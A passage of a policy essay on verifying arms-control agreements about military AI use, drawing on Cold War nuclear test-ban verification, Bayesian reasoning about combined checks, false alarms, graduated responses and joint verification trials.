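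Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, argue that opponents of limits on nuclear testing misrepresented the uncertainties of verification, and that the main obstacle was the unwillingness of several American administrations to stop developing new warheads. The dispute has continued despite better instruments. In November 2025 the CIA director supported President Trump's claim that Russia and China were secretly testing nuclear weapons, according to a news report cited in *Proceedings December 2025* (2026).

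A political choice can still be a reasoned one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, accepted that the American position on inspections carried some risk but judged the risk of having no treaty to be greater. A verifier can express a similar comparison as a rule. It should keep an agreement if

p > L ÷ (L + G)

Here p is how confident the verifier is that the operator is honest, G is what the verifier gains from the agreement if the operator is honest, and L is what it loses if the operator cheats. If L is 12 times G, the verifier needs to be more than 92 per cent sure that the operator is honest. No instrument can provide the values of L and G.

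### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the neighbour needs that 92 per cent and starts out 70 per cent sure that the army is honest. The army then passes three checks. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last column assumes the checks are independent.

| Check | Chance that an honest operator passes | Chance that a cheat passes | Likelihood ratio | Belief in honesty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
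| Attestation | 0.98 | 0.30 | 3.27 | 88 per cent |
| Recomputation | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 94 per cent |
| No whistleblower comes forward | 0.999 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 95 per cent |

The starting odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying them by the three ratios gives odds of 18.8, or a probability of about 95 per cent, which is high enough for the neighbour to keep the agreement.

Now suppose that a cheat who passes attestation always passes recomputation too. This could happen if the army chose its targets on a separate machine that neither check covered. A cheat's chance of passing all three checks is then 0.30 × 1 × 0.80 = 0.24 instead of 0.12. The combined ratio falls from 8.1 to 4.0, and the neighbour's belief reaches only about 90 per cent, which is below the required level even though the army has passed the same checks.

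Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. Because the layers may not be fully independent, a verifier should check whether a single trick could defeat two of them before counting them separately. The same trick is less likely to defeat both evidence from people and evidence from machines, since somebody has to operate the hidden machine. But silence from potential whistleblowers is weak evidence, adding only about one percentage point in the example.

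The starting belief matters at least as much. A neighbour that was 30 per cent confident at the start would be only 78 per cent confident after the same three independent checks. Two ministers who agree on the quality of every check could therefore still disagree about the treaty.

### What to do about an alarm

Checks can also wrongly flag honest operators. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement covers 200 honest sites and two violators, and a test wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest sites and catches 90 per cent of violators. On average, the test flags four honest sites and 1.8 violators, so only about a third of the flagged sites are violators. An official told only that the test catches 90 per cent of violators might assume that nearly every flagged site was guilty.

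Repeating the test casts suspicion on more honest sites. If it runs every month and the errors are random, about 43 of the 200 honest sites will trigger at least one alarm within a year. The verifier could use a stricter threshold that flags one honest site in 1,000 but catches only 60 per cent of violators. Most alarms would then be real, but each test would miss an average of 0.8 violators instead of 0.2. SIPRI warns that a system designed above all to catch every violation becomes overloaded with ambiguous findings and undermines the confidence it was meant to build.

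A one-in-three chance of guilt justifies asking questions, but it is far too low for sanctions. An agreement can therefore set out responses that become more severe as the evidence gets stronger:

1. Questions. The verifier asks privately what happened, and the operator has a few days to answer. SIPRI recommends a standing commission of experts for this, and would allow accusations only after the commission has done its work.
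2. Extra data. The operator opens older log entries that it has committed to by hash, lets the sealed room rerun more of its work, or makes staff available for interviews.
3. Suspension of benefits. The verifier's government stops something the operator values, such as chip deliveries or market access, and restores it once the operator has resolved the problem.

Suppose that questions clear 75 per cent of the honest sites and 30 per cent of the violators, and that extra data clear 90 per cent of the remaining honest sites and 20 per cent of the remaining violators. On average, the numbers of sites still under suspicion would be:

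| Stage | Honest sites | Violators | Share that are violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the alarm | 4 | 1.8 | 31 per cent |
| After questions | 1 | 1.3 | 56 per cent |
| After extra data | 0.1 | 1.0 | 91 per cent |

By the third stage, the verifier can suspend benefits with little risk of punishing an honest operator. But about half of the violators have escaped, so a site that has cleared itself should still face routine checks.

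The steps also take time, which helps a cheat. Daley points out that if a verifier discovers a forbidden training run only after the operator has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Target selection is faster still, and an army could choose all its targets before replying to the first question. The agreement could require an immediate precaution after any alarm, such as disconnecting the model from certain databases until the operator has answered. An honest army would resent this if it happened often, which is another reason to keep false alarms rare.

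An operator may also refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a breach. This would be unfair to a state that refuses because the answer would expose its defences, as Iraq may have done before 2003. The agreement could offer several ways to answer, including some that reveal very little, and treat only a refusal of all of them as a breach.

Graduated responses don't guarantee that anyone will act. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) observes that even perfect verification would not solve the problem of deterring and defeating a state that chose to break the rules.

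### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that attempts to solve these problems separately can make them worse. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any AI training run above a certain size in advance. Each government fears that monitoring will reveal more than whether it is complying. For instance, simple reports on chip use over time might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Each therefore restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other with more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

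Daley adds that better technology can speed up the cycle. An AI system that finds hidden training runs in monitoring data can also find military secrets there, and the monitored state has to consider what future systems might learn from stored data.

The talks of 1958 to 1963 support only part of this argument. Fear of spying limited Soviet offers, and the remaining doubt strengthened the opposition in Congress. But American demands fell from 20 inspections to seven as seismology improved and Kennedy looked for a deal, so doubt doesn't always lead to greater demands, at least when leaders want an agreement. The cycle may be more dangerous for rules about how AI is used than for Daley's example, because checking a system's purpose exposes more than measuring a training run.

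Daley's first remedy, which he calls filterability, is to keep the finding on compliance separate from other information. Before anyone relies on a device, technical experts would measure what it leaks when someone questions it repeatedly or combines its output with other sources. Limits on storage would reduce what future systems could extract. The research he cites has reduced such leakage only in six narrow tasks.

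He also wants to test doubts as rigorously as devices. Anyone who claims that a cheat could evade a check would have to demonstrate it under conditions agreed beforehand, disclose their funding and have the result independently replicated. A panel both sides trusted could examine the sensitive methods and publish only its conclusions and margins of error. This would have helped with Latter's cavern, where a theoretical factor of 300 influenced the debate for years. It would help less if the two governments could not agree on a panel, and Daley expects his remedies only to slow the cycle.

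### Trials before treaties

His third proposal is joint testing before governments commit to positions. The model is the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries worked together in Geneva from 1976. They ran worldwide trials of seismic data exchange, and many of their ideas went into the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That system has 50 main seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones. According to Richards and Zavales, the 50 main stations alone should detect weaker events than experts in 1960 expected a planned network of 170 stations to detect.

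The group's work shows that rivals can settle technical questions before they reach a political agreement. But the agreement may not follow, and the 1996 treaty has still not entered into force.

An earlier joint effort went badly. In late 1959 American, British and Soviet scientists met to discuss new data from underground explosions in Nevada. The Soviet delegation objected that the Americans had used the wrong type of seismometer, and the three sides attached separate statements to their report. They met during the negotiations, when every technical concession could change the number of inspections. Their failure supports Daley's advice to start early, although one failure and one success don't prove much.

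Trials can also expose a bad rule. In 1960 the Soviet Union proposed that inspectors could visit the site of a seismic event only if instruments had located it within an area of 200 square kilometres and at a depth of less than 60 kilometres. The following year the United States exploded a three-kiloton device 350 metres under New Mexico. The real site lay outside the permitted area around the estimated position, and the estimated depth was about 130 kilometres. Under the Soviet rule, the explosion would have been classed as an earthquake and inspectors could not have visited the site.

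The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a narrower dispute. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, and American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They estimated the size of each explosion from the strength of its seismic waves, but that relationship varies with the rock. Based on the formulas that Richards and Zavales quote, an analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate a permitted 150-kiloton explosion at the main Soviet site to be about 470 kilotons. American experts corrected for this but disagreed about how much to correct.

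In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans also placed a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they could estimate the size of the explosion from the wave's speed without relying on distant seismometers. Two years later, both countries ratified the 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, with new verification rules. Van Der Vink and Paine credit the negotiations of that decade with changing attitudes to Soviet compliance. The experiment probably helped, but by 1988 relations had improved greatly and the limit was already 14 years old.

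American and Chinese researchers could run a similar experiment on AI. Shih and colleagues call for research on verification that both countries trust, and say the methods still need testing. One team could hide targeting requests among convoy requests on a spare cluster, using invented maps and units, while the other team used its equipment to try to find them. The teams would then swap roles. After enough rounds, both governments would have measured values instead of guesses such as 0.30 and 0.50, and could see how often two checks failed together.

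Each team would probably withhold its best evasion methods, so the measured detection rates would be too high. The results would also go out of date quickly, because a screening program that catches this year's evasions may miss next year's, whereas the rock under Nevada behaves much as it did in 1988. Daley therefore proposes short, repeated cycles, which could begin with unofficial exercises or with parallel ones in each country.
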